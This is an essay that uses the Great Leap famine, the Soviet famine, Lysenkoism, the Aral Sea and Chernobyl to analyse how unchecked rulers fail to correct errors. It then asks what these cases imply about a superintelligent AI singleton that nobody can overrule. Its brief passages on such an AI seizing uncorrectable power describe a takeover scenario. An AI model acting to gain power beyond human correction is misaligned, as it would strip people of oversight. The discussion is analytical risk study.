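# Uncorrected errors of unchecked rulers, and what they imply about rule by a single superintelligence

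## The comparison and the disasters it rests on

Several of the deadliest policy failures of the twentieth century happened under governments that nobody could overrule. During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials kept collecting grain from villages that were running out of it. Soviet planners diverted two rivers to irrigate cotton, and most of the Aral Sea dried up. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist backed by Stalin, drove genetics out of Soviet schools and laboratories. Somebody in the country usually knew the policy was failing, but it continued, sometimes for decades.

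Famine caused most of the deaths. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) estimates that famine killed about seventy million people in the twentieth century. More than sixty percent of them died in economies without markets, such as Mao's China and Stalin's Soviet Union.

These episodes bear on artificial intelligence because a single AI system, far more able than any person, could one day hold power that nobody can take back. Like Mao, it would have no rivals to correct it, but unlike him, it would be hard to fool with invented harvest figures. To judge whether it would repeat his mistakes, we need to define some terms and be careful about what we infer from history, since no ruler of this kind has ever existed.

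### Rulers, checks and singletons

An unchecked authority is a ruler or ruling body that no court, election, free press, rival or outside power can force to change course. An outside check is any person or institution that the ruler does not control and that can expose or reverse the ruler's errors. Examples are a newspaper that prints the death rate and a neighbouring state that takes in refugees and listens to them.

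No historical ruler was unchecked in every respect, if only because rulers die and their colleagues plot against them. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) recounts that genetics returned to Soviet teaching after 1964 because Stalin was dead and his successor Nikita Khrushchev, who had also supported Lysenko, had just lost power.

A superintelligence is an AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. This definition covers only ability, so a superintelligence could have good aims or terrible ones.

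The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), defines a singleton as any arrangement of the world that puts one decision-maker above all others. That decision-maker can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart. A singleton's authority is not always unchecked, since voters in the world republic could still dismiss their government. The troubling case is a singleton in which one superintelligence rules and nobody can correct it.

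Bostrom argues that when one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake or invade it. Its people may emigrate, foreign technology seeps in, and the example of happier neighbours can inspire reform. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, though a good one might keep a variety of societies inside itself as insurance.

People outside Stalin's and Mao's countries could criticise their errors, but this sometimes made very little difference. In 1946 the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky translated one of Lysenko's books so that colleagues abroad could judge it. They judged it to be bad, but in 1948 Stalin backed Lysenko completely.

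### How a ruler corrects an error

Suppose a harvest comes in a third below plan, under a government that has already decided how much grain to collect. Someone who sees the thin fields has to report them, and the ruler has to believe that report over any that contradict it. The ruler also has to want to do something, and might not if the grain is feeding the cities or paying for imported machines. The ruler then has to issue orders that reach the district before the food runs out. After that, the ruler has to see what the orders did, because a first correction is often too small or wrong in some new way, and then the sequence starts again.

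Correcting an error takes six steps: something happens, someone reports it, and the ruler believes the report, wants to act on it, acts, and sees the result. If any step fails, the error can stand. The village stays hungry if a kind ruler never hears about it, or if a well-informed one does not care.

If each of the five steps after the event works four times out of five, independently of the rest, the ruler completes the sequence only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In a frightened bureaucracy the steps are probably not independent, because the same fear that stops a county secretary from reporting a bad harvest can stop a minister from passing the report on, or from telling the leader that the remedy failed.

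Different steps in the sequence failed in different disasters. Chinese officials inflated their harvest figures, so the reports were false. Stalin heard plenty of criticism of Lysenko but preferred not to believe it. Because the central government set grain quotas in advance, it was hard to act in time even when the information was accurate enough to act on. In the case of the Aral Sea, the ministry tracked tonnes of cotton, which did not show what was happening to the sea.

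Outside checks also work on particular steps. A free newspaper can report what officials withheld. An election gives the ruler a selfish reason to want the right thing. The economist Amartya Sen's claim that functioning democracies do not have famines relies on both effects.

### The cases and their death tolls

| Case | Dates | Place | Deaths or other loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lysenko's hold on Soviet biology | 1931 to 1964 | Soviet Union | Many geneticists and agronomists, exact number unknown |
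| Soviet famine | 1932 to 1933 | Soviet Union, with very heavy losses in Ukraine and Kazakhstan | 5 to 10.8 million deaths |
| Great Leap Forward and its famine | 1958 to 1961 | China, mostly the countryside | 16.5 to 45 million deaths |
| Drying of the Aral Sea | From the 1960s | Soviet Central Asia | More than 90 percent of the sea's volume |
| Chernobyl reactor accident | April 1986 | Soviet Ukraine | 30 workers within months; projections of later cancer deaths run from thousands to tens of thousands |

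The Chinese range is so wide because nobody counted the people who starved. Researchers estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year:

excess deaths = all deaths − (normal death rate × population × number of years)

Estimates of the famine's death toll depend heavily on the normal death rate that researchers assume. China had roughly 659 million people in 1961, so raising the assumed rate by one death per thousand people a year lowers the toll for three famine years by about two million.

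The highest estimate, the historian Frank Dikötter's 45 million, seems the least well supported. Ó Gráda (2011) reviewed it sceptically in *Great Leap into Famine*. Dikötter assumed a normal death rate of 10 per thousand. The rate just after the 1949 revolution was probably about 25, and Ó Gráda finds it highly unlikely that the Communists cut it so far in under a decade. Dikötter also took another scholar's total of 32.5 million and raised it by about half, based on mismatches between party archives and local gazetteers. Earlier estimates by specialist demographers ranged from 18 to 32.5 million, and the low figure of 16.5 million in Meng and colleagues goes back to a 1981 study.

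Some larger figures include more than deaths. *China's Great Famine*, a Cato Institute article, finds that China's population was 52 million below its earlier trend. That shortfall includes babies who were never born as well as people who died early.

The order of events in China matters as much as the total. Grain output rose almost every year from 1949 to 1957. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise rapidly, and harvests fell widely in 1959 and 1960. The state took too much grain in the autumn of 1959, village stores ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. Reports from Xinyang, in Henan province, shook Mao in late October 1960, and by Ó Gráda's account the retreat from the campaign began then, months after deaths had peaked.

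The government had banned private grain stores and private trade, and it stopped people from leaving. This made it, as Meng and colleagues put it, the sole insurer of food consumption, so when it misjudged the harvest, the peasants had very little to fall back on.

The Soviet government had early warning of famine. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2021) describes a poor harvest in 1931, two years after the state began forcing peasants into collective farms. News of starvation reached Moscow, but the government did not lower procurement, the compulsory delivery of grain to the state. Hungry villages ate their seed, which helped make the next harvest worse. In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to keep peasants from leaving, and deaths peaked in the following months.

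About seven million people died in the famine, according to the most cited estimate. Estimates differ because officials failed to register many deaths, especially those of infants, so comparing the censuses from before and after the famine does not establish the death toll. Between 2.6 and 3.9 million of the dead were in Ukraine and another 1 to 1.5 million in Kazakhstan. The Harvard Ukrainian Research Institute's *Total Direct Famine Losses in Ukraine by Region, 1932-1934* also gives the upper Ukrainian figure, which is about 13 percent of Ukraine's population.

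Lysenko's career overlapped with that famine and benefited from it. In 1931 the authorities ordered farms to adopt his method of chilling seed before sowing, although experts had advised thorough testing first. By 1935 the method had proved too laborious to use, or even harmful. Lysenko blamed enemies, and in 1938 he became president of the national academy of agricultural sciences. Borinskaya and colleagues report that the state shot 12 of the academy's 52 members between 1936 and 1938. Nikolai Vavilov, the leading Soviet plant geneticist, died of starvation in prison in 1943. A staged academy session in August 1948 ended open research in genetics for sixteen years. The amount of food the country lost as a result of these events is much harder to establish than the names of those imprisoned.

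The Aral Sea disaster unfolded more slowly. In 1960 the sea covered 68,000 square kilometres and held 1,083 cubic kilometres of water, according to the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, and its two rivers brought in about 53 cubic kilometres a year. That inflow replaced roughly a twentieth of the sea's water annually, so anyone who diverted most of it could expect the sea to shrink within decades. National Geographic's *Can the Aral Sea be reborn?* quotes a forecast, made when the water had only begun to fall, that the sea would essentially be gone by the turn of the century. By the early 2020s its volume had fallen fifteenfold.

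Chernobyl killed few people at once. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Chernobyl at 40* lists 30 plant workers who died in the explosion or of radiation sickness within months, and about 350,000 people who had to leave their homes. The familiar figure of 4,000 deaths comes from an international expert review. According to WHO's *Chernobyl*, it covers only the more exposed groups (emergency workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas) and combines known cancer deaths with a statistical prediction. Estimates of the full toll run into the tens of thousands, and Scientific American attributed the gap to disagreements over method and how little is known about radiation damage.

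### Not knowing and not minding

A death toll does not show what the ruler knew. Suppose a ruler orders engineers to drain a marsh and plant wheat, and nobody has worked out that the marsh feeds the wells of a town downstream. The wells fail and people die. One accurate survey would have stopped the work. This is an information failure, meaning that the harm happens because the ruler holds false beliefs about the world or about what the policy is doing.

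If the ruler had that survey and read its prediction of dry wells and deaths, the draining could still go ahead because the ruler wanted the wheat more. This would be an objective failure, in which the ruler knows about the harm and accepts or intends it, so a better survey would not have saved anybody.

An awkward case in between is wilful ignorance, which a ruler causes by punishing or avoiding people who would report the truth. Suppose that the ruler jailed a surveyor last year for criticising a canal. Surveyors have since sent only good news, and the ruler sincerely believes that the wells are safe. The belief is false, and the ruler is still to blame for it. Ó Gráda places Mao roughly here. He writes of "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance", which he distinguishes from knowingly starving millions, and he blames the leadership's late discovery of the famine on the closed style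 of government it had created.

Rulers seldom leave a clear record of what they believed, so sorting real disasters into these classes is difficult and often bitterly disputed. The distinction matters for AI because greater intelligence could plausibly correct ignorance, but it would not obviously stop a ruler from wanting the wrong thing.

### What a precedent can prove

A historical disaster can support a claim about an AI ruler if the mechanism that produced the error would also apply to that ruler. Establishing this requires identifying the mechanism, determining which property of the historical ruler it depended on, and asking whether a superintelligent ruler would have the same property.

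Chinese grain procurement is a good test of the comparison. Meng and colleagues argue that the state set each region's deliveries in advance, based on past harvests, and could not adjust them when the crop failed. They attribute this to weak administration and political tension, which made communication between the centre and the regions slow and difficult. A superintelligence with its own instruments in every field might not have that weakness, in which case the famine gives little reason to expect it to fail in the same way. The famine would be more relevant if the superintelligence still depended on frightened subordinates for its figures.

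After the 1931 harvest, by contrast, the Soviet government received news of starvation and kept grain procurement at the same level. On the most natural reading, this decision depended on how the leadership ranked grain against peasants' lives, and the definition of superintelligence doesn't rule out such a ranking.

Bostrom writes that some singletons might have the usual vices of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity, lack of imagination and a tendency to micro-manage, but that it would be a mistake to assume that every singleton must have them.

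All five cases are remembered because they went badly, and the list leaves out every unchecked ruler who avoided disaster. The cases can therefore show that a mechanism is real and what conditions sustain it, but not how often unchecked rule ends in disaster.

Some writers on AI risk argue from analogy alone, without explaining the mechanism. They liken Chinese planners in the Great Leap Forward, who pursued impossible targets while bad news went unheard, to today's AI developers, who they say pursue benchmark scores while playing down signs of danger. They also say that Chernobyl's operators ran a test with safety systems switched off because the test was politically important, and suggest that a laboratory might likewise continue a risky experiment because of its schedule.

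These pairings show that institutions sometimes carry on despite warnings. But both compare Mao or the reactor's managers to the humans who build AI, and neither includes an AI that governs. Even if the likeness were perfect, we would learn only how companies and governments behave before such a ruler exists.

The resemblance can also hide a dispute over whether insiders in the Great Leap knew the targets meant famine, as the pairing assumes. Some local officials and planners may well have known, but Ó Gráda finds it plausible that the leaders in Beijing took a long time to grasp the scale of the catastrophe. If he is right, the people with the power to stop the famine had built a government in which warnings did not reach them, so they were mostly not defying warnings during its worst months.

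## False harvest reports in China, 1958 to 1960

On 8 June 1958 officials of a commune in Henan, one of the huge collective farms of the Great Leap Forward, announced a wheat yield of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15 tonnes per hectare. The record lasted three days. By the end of the month officials in Hebei had claimed 5,103 jin, and in September Qinghai, a poor province in the far west, claimed 8,585. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces the rice record from 3,275 jin per mu in Fujian on 12 July to 60,437 in Guangdong on 5 September.

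The Guangdong claim equals 45 kilograms of rice per square metre. That is 24 times a world record set in 2023, when a demonstration field of modern hybrid rice in Sichuan yielded about 2,500 jin per mu (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2023, *China's Hybrid Rice Output Sets World Record at 1,251 Kg Per Mu*).

People called these feats "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite. They were publicity, but the provincial totals that reached Beijing were also false. Shandong reported a grain harvest of 50 million tonnes for 1958, overstating the real harvest of about 12.3 million by 308 percent. Sichuan, the most populous province, reported double its real harvest. Jilin, which specialised in heavy industry, had the smallest overstatement of the 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures, at 13.4 percent. Together the 22 provinces reported about 417 million tonnes, against a real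 harvest of about 186 million.

### Fear, ambition and targets

Officials had recently seen sceptics punished. In June 1957 the Communist Party began the Anti-Rightist Campaign, a purge of people who had criticised its policies, and within about a year it had branded nearly half a million of them as rightists. Objecting to the way the state collected grain was one of the surest ways to be branded. Many of the accused were sent to labour camps. In early 1958 Mao made Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, the leaders in charge of economic planning, publicly confess to being too cautious. Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan, lost his post, while Ke Qingshi, who backed Mao loudly, rose to the Politburo, the party's inner leadership.

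*The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) tested whether the purge made officials exaggerate harvests. The study took the number of purge victims in about 1,400 counties from local histories, and found 1,888 high-yield claims from 865 counties in the party newspaper, People's Daily. Counties with more victims were more likely to announce a record yield, though the link is statistically rather weak.

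The link between the purge and grain collection is firmer. He and Wu call collection excessive if it left a county with less than 165 kilograms of grain per person for the year, roughly the amount needed to live on. During the Great Leap, a county with 226 purge victims was 11 percentage points more likely to be left with less than that than a county with 55, and its death rate was about 8 percent higher.

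The result held even in counties that had changed their party secretary between the purge and the famine, which suggests that it wasn't simply due to zealous leaders who both purged more people and seized more grain. He and Wu also compared counties on either side of the old front line of the civil war. Those just south of the line, which the Communists had captured later, had more purge victims in 1957 and 1958 and more deaths in 1960, but were otherwise much like their neighbours. Fear therefore seems fairly well supported as a motive.

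The evidence on ambition is weaker. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces whose leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces whose leaders were alternates, who could still be promoted to full membership. It reported that excess procurement was about 3 percent higher under alternates, and that rank alone could explain about 17 percent of the excess death rate.

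Those percentages are no longer safe to use. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that the article may have described its statistical models and compiled its data incorrectly, making its core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable, so nobody can simply rerun the analysis.

The journal refers readers to two later works that examine the errors. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) still finds a career effect, but a very uneven one. Among leaders who ranked close to the line between alternate and full membership, the difference in grain procurement was three times the average difference between the two groups. Kung suggests this may be why Mao singled out some lower-ranked but radical full members for promotion shortly before the Leap, as an example to less motivated full members. But China had fewer than thirty provinces, so only a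 handful of their leaders can have ranked near the line, and Kung also co-wrote the article in doubt. *A Tragedy of the Nomenklatura?* (Yang, Xu and Tao, 2014) considers political loyalty as well as career incentives. A leader who believed in the Leap might have collected too much grain even without a prospect of promotion, and with so few leaders to compare, it is hard to tell believers from careerists.

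Officials were also responding to targets set by Beijing. From 1958 the central government gave most counties a grain yield target based on their location, and all the targets seem to have been unrealistically high. Liu and Zhou (2022), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, compared counties near the lines where the target changed. Neighbouring counties should have similar soil and weather, so if more people died on the side with the higher target, the target is the likely reason. A target one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between a county and the average) led to 18 more deaths per thousand people in 1960, which is more than the 10 to 13 deaths per thousand that Chinese counties normally recorded in a year from all causes.

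The first false numbers therefore came from above, as targets. A county secretary with an impossible target could either report his real harvest and admit failure, when failure looked like disloyalty, or report a figure near the target.

### How a figure doubled on the way to Beijing

Harvest figures went up through the Chinese state one level at a time, and at each level superiors judged an official partly by the figures he sent them. An official might receive a figure from the level below, knowing that neighbouring districts were inflating theirs. If he passed it on unchanged, his own district would look backward. If he lowered it, he would be accusing his subordinates of lying and casting doubt on the Great Leap Forward. Raising it a little would do him no harm, at least until the state came to collect the grain he had reported.

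Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes and officials at five levels, from the village up to the province, each add 15 percent. The figure becomes 115, then 132, 152, 175 and finally 201:

100 × 1.15⁵ ≈ 201

The reported harvest has doubled, though each official has exaggerated only modestly. The prefectural official who raises the figure from 152 to 175 may not know how much the village really harvested. Shandong's fourfold overstatement would require each of the five levels to add about 32 percent, while Jilin's would require only about 2.5 percent. The real additions were surely less regular, and some communes made up a number.

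The exaggerated reports did harm because the state used them to calculate how much grain to take. According to He and Wu, Beijing told officials to buy 80 to 90 percent of each farm's surplus, meaning what remained of the harvest after the farm's own needs. If the village grows 100 tonnes and needs 80 for food, seed and animal feed, its true surplus is 20 tonnes. At a rate of 85 percent, the state should take 17 tonnes, which leaves the village enough for its needs. But if the reported harvest is 201 tonnes, the calculated surplus is 121 tonnes and the state's share is 103 tonnes, more than the village grew.

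Officials who had announced a record harvest could not ask for a lower quota without admitting that they had lied. Many instead accused peasants of hiding grain, and they searched houses, detained heads of households and withheld rations. Nationally, the state took 40 percent more grain in 1959 than in 1957, although the harvest had fallen by 13 percent.

### Why Beijing had no second source

In most countries a food shortage raises food prices, whatever officials say about the harvest. China had banned private grain trade in 1953, so there was no market price to rise when a county ran out of food.

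The party controlled the newspapers and used them to celebrate the reported record yields, so they did not correct the false reports. Leaders toured the countryside, but local officials usually staged what they saw.

The National Bureau of Statistics was poorly placed to catch false harvest reports because it had no field offices of its own and relied on local bureaus that answered to local leaders. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised the heads of the provincial bureaus to report whatever figures would please their leaders and to keep the genuine ones in case Beijing asked for them. Some provinces may therefore have had accurate harvest figures on file when they sent false ones to the capital.

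Beijing could not easily track even the grain itself, because local officials ran the granaries that the central government owned. From 1958 it stopped trying to manage the grain that stayed within each province and asked only for a net delivery. The tours, the statistics and the granaries all depended on the officials whose honesty was in question.

In 1959 a few local officials did tell Beijing that they were short of grain. The central government showed concern but asked them to find a solution themselves. A few months later they reported that the problem was under control, although the famine had got worse. After Mao purged his defence minister that year for criticising the Leap and its false figures, officials had even more reason to stay quiet.

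Meanwhile, Mao and his colleagues worried in 1958 about what to do with the surplus grain they expected, and Mao proposed sowing less to rest the soil. The area under grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959.

China also exported more grain than it imported, by 4.16 million tonnes in 1959, the most in any year of the 1950s or 1960s, and by 2.66 million in 1960, when the famine was at its worst. Those net exports would have given about 20 million people a full subsistence ration for both years, at 165 kilograms per person a year. Granaries around the country held a further 16.5 million tonnes in 1960.

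### What Beijing and the provinces did with the grain

Fan and colleagues tried to infer what leaders in Beijing and provincial officials knew about the famine from what each group did with the grain it controlled.

Beijing decided how much grain each province had to send to other provinces or abroad. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the remaining state grain to sell back to villages that had run short. If Beijing knew which provinces were starving and wanted to help, it should have taken less grain from them, and provincial officials, if they knew, should have sold more back to the villages.

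Fan and colleagues used figures for each province from 1954 to 1966 to estimate, year by year, how both flows varied with the severity of the famine. They allowed for lasting differences between provinces, nationwide changes from year to year, population, urbanisation, rainfall and the amount of grain collected. The table gives their estimates for every 100 tonnes by which a province's harvest fell short of its average for 1955 to 1957.

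| Year | Change in grain sent out of the province (tonnes) | Change in grain returned to villages (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1958 | −3 (not distinguishable from zero) | +13 |
| 1959 | +4 (not distinguishable from zero) | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 (not distinguishable from zero) | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

When floods ruined harvests in several provinces in 1954 and 1956, Beijing took much less grain from them. Beijing stopped making such reductions in 1958 and resumed them in 1961. Throughout the whole period, provincial officials returned extra grain to villages that were short of it.

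Fan and colleagues repeated the analysis using three measures of the famine other than the harvest shortfall: official death rates, the number of people born in each year according to the 1990 census, and child deaths reported in a 1988 survey of about 460,000 women. By these measures, the provinces with the worst famine sent out more grain in 1959. By then, their officials were generally also returning more grain to the villages.

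The extra grain came partly from local stores, which shrank fastest where the famine was worst. Provincial officials had already claimed record harvests, and they often drew on these stores without reporting the relief to Beijing. They could not return nearly enough grain this way.

Meng and colleagues attribute the over-collection to quotas that could not adjust to the harvest. Fan and colleagues object that the system had adjusted before. After the 1954 flood, Beijing cut Hubei's procurement from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent in 0.45 million tonnes of grain, although Hubei normally supplied other provinces. In their view, the system became rigid in 1959 and 1960 because Beijing didn't know an adjustment was needed.

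Inferring what a government knew from what it did assumes that it had good intentions. A government that knew about the famine but put exports first would have moved grain in the same way as one that knew nothing. In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, Dikötter argues that Mao had many reports of the horror and demanded more grain anyway. Fan and colleagues answer that peasants were the party's base, that famine had helped bring down several dynasties, and that Mao did eventually reverse his policies. The grain statistics can't settle this dispute because it is about Mao's character and interests.

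I think a well-informed but callous leader would not have cut sowing, because he would still have wanted a big harvest to export and to feed the cities. The cut makes sense only if the leadership thought it had grain to spare. It is good evidence that Beijing falsely believed this when it planned the 1959 crop, but it doesn't show what Mao knew a year later.

### Flattery and the wish to believe it

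Mao must have known that subordinates flatter their superiors, so why didn't he mark their figures down? *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993), a standard economic model of this problem, describes a boss who pays a worker to estimate something, such as the size of a harvest. The boss already has a rough estimate and will never learn the true answer, so he can reward careful work only by paying the worker more when their estimates agree. This encourages effort, because careful estimates tend to be close to the truth and therefore to each other. But it also encourages the worker to guess what the boss thinks and shift the estimate towards it.

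Suppose the boss expects a harvest of 120 tonnes. The worker measures 80 but, knowing this, reports 100, halfway between the two. A boss who understands the habit can work backwards: 2 × 100 − 120 = 80. But the worker has only a rough idea of what the boss expects. If he thought the boss expected 140, the same report of 100 would mean he had measured 60. The boss can allow for this and be right on average, but any single estimate will be less accurate than an honest report would be.

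In 1958, the 22 provinces together claimed about 2.25 times their real harvest. Dividing every claim by 2.25 would have given Beijing the correct total, but it would have put Shandong at 22 million tonnes instead of its actual 12.3 million, and Jilin at 2.7 million instead of its actual 5.3 million. A planner using those numbers would have taken grain from Shandong to relieve Jilin. A cleverer ruler might choose better discounts, perhaps by using past harvests and the weather, but would still need independent measurement to learn which provinces had lied most.

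Even with the crude correction, Mao would have seen that China had no surplus. His government did correct for exaggeration, but by far too little. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, gave a corrected estimate of 425 million tonnes for the year's harvest and guaranteed at least 375 million. The real harvest was about 200 million tonnes, so even the guaranteed minimum was nearly double the true figure.

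In Prendergast's model, the boss discounts flattery correctly and so does not make systematic mistakes. Fan and colleagues conclude that Mao failed to do this probably because he wanted the figures to be true. His mistake in 1958 may have been innocent, since lying on this scale was new and experience of earlier, more honest reports would have led him to discount too little. This explanation is less convincing for 1959, when the reported national harvest was still 59 percent too high by the figures He and Wu cite. Mao had grown up in a peasant family and could have judged some of the claims for himself. They were also useful to him for morale and for silencing colleagues who thought the Leap was rash.

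Mao also told everyone what he hoped to hear, which the boss in Prendergast's model would avoid. *Why Yes Men*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, points out that a boss in the model should hide his opinion for as long as possible, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually advertise theirs. Hanson's main explanation is that most bosses have bosses too, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. That fits a county or provincial secretary well, but not Mao, who had nobody above him. Hanson also suggests that bosses do it to show dominance, which might fit Mao.

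Subordinates do not inevitably flatter their superiors. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz show that a better-designed contract would lead the worker in Prendergast's model to both work hard and report truthfully. Mao's government rewarded agreement and punished doubt, so he was largely responsible for his own ignorance.

Only after the news from Xinyang reached him in late October 1960 did Mao send colleagues to different regions and ask his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. The guards had no harvest targets to meet, and he could have sent them at any time in the previous two years. Early in 1961 Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home province of Hunan and learned how false the figures had been. China imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain that year.

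## Grain quotas that could not follow the harvest

The Chinese state could have taken too much grain even if every official had reported the harvest honestly, because it set each region's deliveries before anyone knew the size of the crop. Planners set targets at the start of the year, and collectors took the grain in October and November. Officials measured the harvest only afterward and often needed more than a year to verify it, so the targets were usually based on harvests at least two years old. Meng and colleagues argue that this delay caused a large share of the famine deaths and explains an odd geographic pattern in them.

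### Enough food on average

They first estimate how much food the countryside had. They took grain output in 19 provinces, using official figures that statisticians had corrected after Mao's death, and subtracted what the state collected and did not sell back. In 1959 this left 237 kilograms of grain for each rural person, or 2,329 calories a day. They estimate that preventing mass death required 804 calories a day, averaged over adults, children and the old. On these figures, the countryside kept almost three times that amount a few months before deaths peaked.

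The 804 calories look too low. Meng and colleagues assume that a man can stay alive on 900 calories a day and scale everyone else's needs from that figure, though they acknowledge there is little evidence on this. Their minimum is about 82 kilograms of grain a year, half the 165 kilograms that He and Wu treat as roughly enough to live on. They also set nothing aside for seed or animal feed. An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China's Great Leap*, put rural supplies in 1959 at only 193 kilograms per person, apparently because they do not add back the grain the state resold to villages.

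Still, 193 kilograms is more than 165. If villages had shared the grain evenly, most people could probably have survived, though with far less to spare than a factor of three suggests. Some places must therefore have kept much less than the average.

### How the better farmland went hungrier

In China in 1959 and 1960, provinces that could grow more grain per person had higher death rates. Where markets distribute food, one would expect the worst hunger in regions that grow little and cannot afford to buy more. Meng and colleagues find no clear relationship between grain capacity and death rates in ordinary years, and the pattern had disappeared by 1961, when the government had begun to respond to the famine.

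They explain it by the way planners set the quotas. The state aimed to leave every region enough for food and seed and to take everything above that, so it took a larger share from fertile regions. Let P̂ be the harvest per person that planners expected, P the actual harvest, and c the fixed allowance that each person was supposed to keep. Then:

procurement = P̂ − c

food kept = P − (P̂ − c) = c − (P̂ − P)

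The last bracketed term, P̂ − P, is the production gap, the expected harvest minus the actual one. Every kilogram missing from the harvest comes out of the peasants' food, because the state takes the same amount regardless.

Suppose planners expect a grain harvest of 400 kilograms per person in one region and 250 in another, and plan to leave people in each region 220. Both harvests then fall by a fifth, perhaps because of drought or because insects spread after the campaign to exterminate sparrows.

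| Kilograms per person | Richer region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
| Procurement, fixed in advance | 180 | 30 |
| Actual harvest | 320 | 200 |
| Production gap | 80 | 50 |
| Food kept | 140 | 170 |

The richer region grows 60 percent more grain than the poorer one but ends up with less to eat. When both harvests fall by a fifth, the richer region loses more grain, and the plan had already taken the surplus that might have cushioned the loss. By He and Wu's standard of 165 kilograms, people in the richer region starve while those in the poorer region have just enough to live on.

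The grain in this example is nearly enough to meet the plan and keep everybody alive. If the two regions have equal populations, the state collects 210 kilograms from every two people, one in each region. If it had collected 190, taking 155 from the person in the richer region and 35 from the person in the poorer one, each would have kept 165. The cities and the export trade would have received about a tenth less grain.

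The example involves no false reporting. Meng and colleagues assume that planners took the verified harvest from two years earlier and projected it forward at the region's recent growth rate. If a region had harvested 370 kilograms per person two years earlier and its harvests were growing by 4 percent a year, planners would expect 400 kilograms per person (370 × 1.04² ≈ 400). Inflated reports would raise that figure and widen the gap, but the forecast can be wrong even when the reports are accurate.

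Fixed quotas even gave Beijing some protection against dishonest reports. If the state takes everything above an allowance, a village can keep more food by hiding part of its harvest, and village leaders had often done so. A quota set in advance leaves much less to gain from lying about this year's crop. But it also stays the same when a village honestly reports a crop failure.

### Rebuilding the harvest from weather and soil

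One possible objection is that the fertile provinces with high death rates might just have been those that exaggerated their harvests most. Statisticians have since revised the figures, but they may not have removed all the exaggeration.

Meng and colleagues therefore estimated the harvests without using any output figures from the Great Leap. They first measured how grain output from 1949 to 1957 and from 1962 to 1982 depended on temperature, rainfall, the land's suitability for grain, rural population and land area, which together accounted for 93 percent of the variation. They then applied this relationship to the weather, land and population of 1958 to 1960 to estimate each province's harvest. Weather stations had recorded the temperatures and rainfall for scientific use, and nobody is known to have tampered with the records.

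This method estimates what a province would have grown if people had farmed it normally. It could overstate the harvest where officials had sent farm workers to make steel, and if those places were also the most fertile, the pattern might not be real. Meng and colleagues checked several signs of political zeal, including attendance at communal canteens and the number of people purged in 1957, and found that zeal was, if anything, lower in the more fertile provinces.

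Death records could be false too, so the researchers also used a one percent sample of the 1990 census to count how many surviving members of farming households had been born in each year. A severe famine leaves few survivors born in the years around it, because infants die and starving women have fewer babies. In the average county, the group born in 1959 and 1960 was about 70 percent as large as the groups born between 1954 and 1957. In the worst-hit county it was less than 14 percent as large, while in about one county in nine it was no smaller.

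The researchers had weather records for 511 counties. Counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors born in the famine years, even compared with other counties in the same province. These counts come from a census taken thirty years later, so officials in 1960 could not have falsified them. They miss the deaths of old people and cannot separate babies who died from babies who were never born, but they show the same pattern as the death rates.

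### How many deaths the rule explains

To estimate how many people died because of the rule, Meng and colleagues calculated the production gap for each province from 1954 to 1964 and compared death rates at different sizes of gap. They then estimated how many people would have died if every gap had been zero. The difference between that number and the estimated deaths with the actual gaps is 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths, depending on whether the calculation allows for political zeal and for nationwide changes from year to year. With officially reported harvests in place of the rebuilt ones, the range is 29 to 40 percent. If 30 million people died in the famine, the main estimate would mean that the rule caused roughly 10 to 13 million of those deaths.

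The percentages make this estimate look more precise than it is. For a province with no urban population, the predicted death rate is 13.6 per thousand when the gap is close to zero, 16.3 when it is 30 to 50 kilograms per person, and about 14.3 for larger gaps, where hunger should have been worse. The 16.3 has a standard error of about 3, so the peak may be partly chance. A straight line fitted to all the data slopes upwards, which supports the general idea, but the exact share of deaths depends on estimates that do not rise steadily with the gap.

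The sample also leaves out Sichuan, one of the worst-hit provinces, because it has no death figures for 1958 and 1959. The data cannot separate deaths caused by the state taking too much grain from deaths caused by its slowness to send any back. A zero gap everywhere would also have meant less grain for the cities, a loss the calculation does not include. Meng and colleagues reply that China as a whole had enough food.

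The quotas were less rigid in practice than the formula implies. If the state had never adjusted them, each extra kilogram in the production gap would have reduced the peasants' food by a full kilogram. The actual reduction was about half a kilogram in ordinary years and about 0.7 in the famine years. The government normally absorbed about half of the gap, which supports the objection by Fan and colleagues that the system had adjusted before. The increase to 0.7 is within the margin of error, so these figures alone do not show that the system became more rigid during the Leap.

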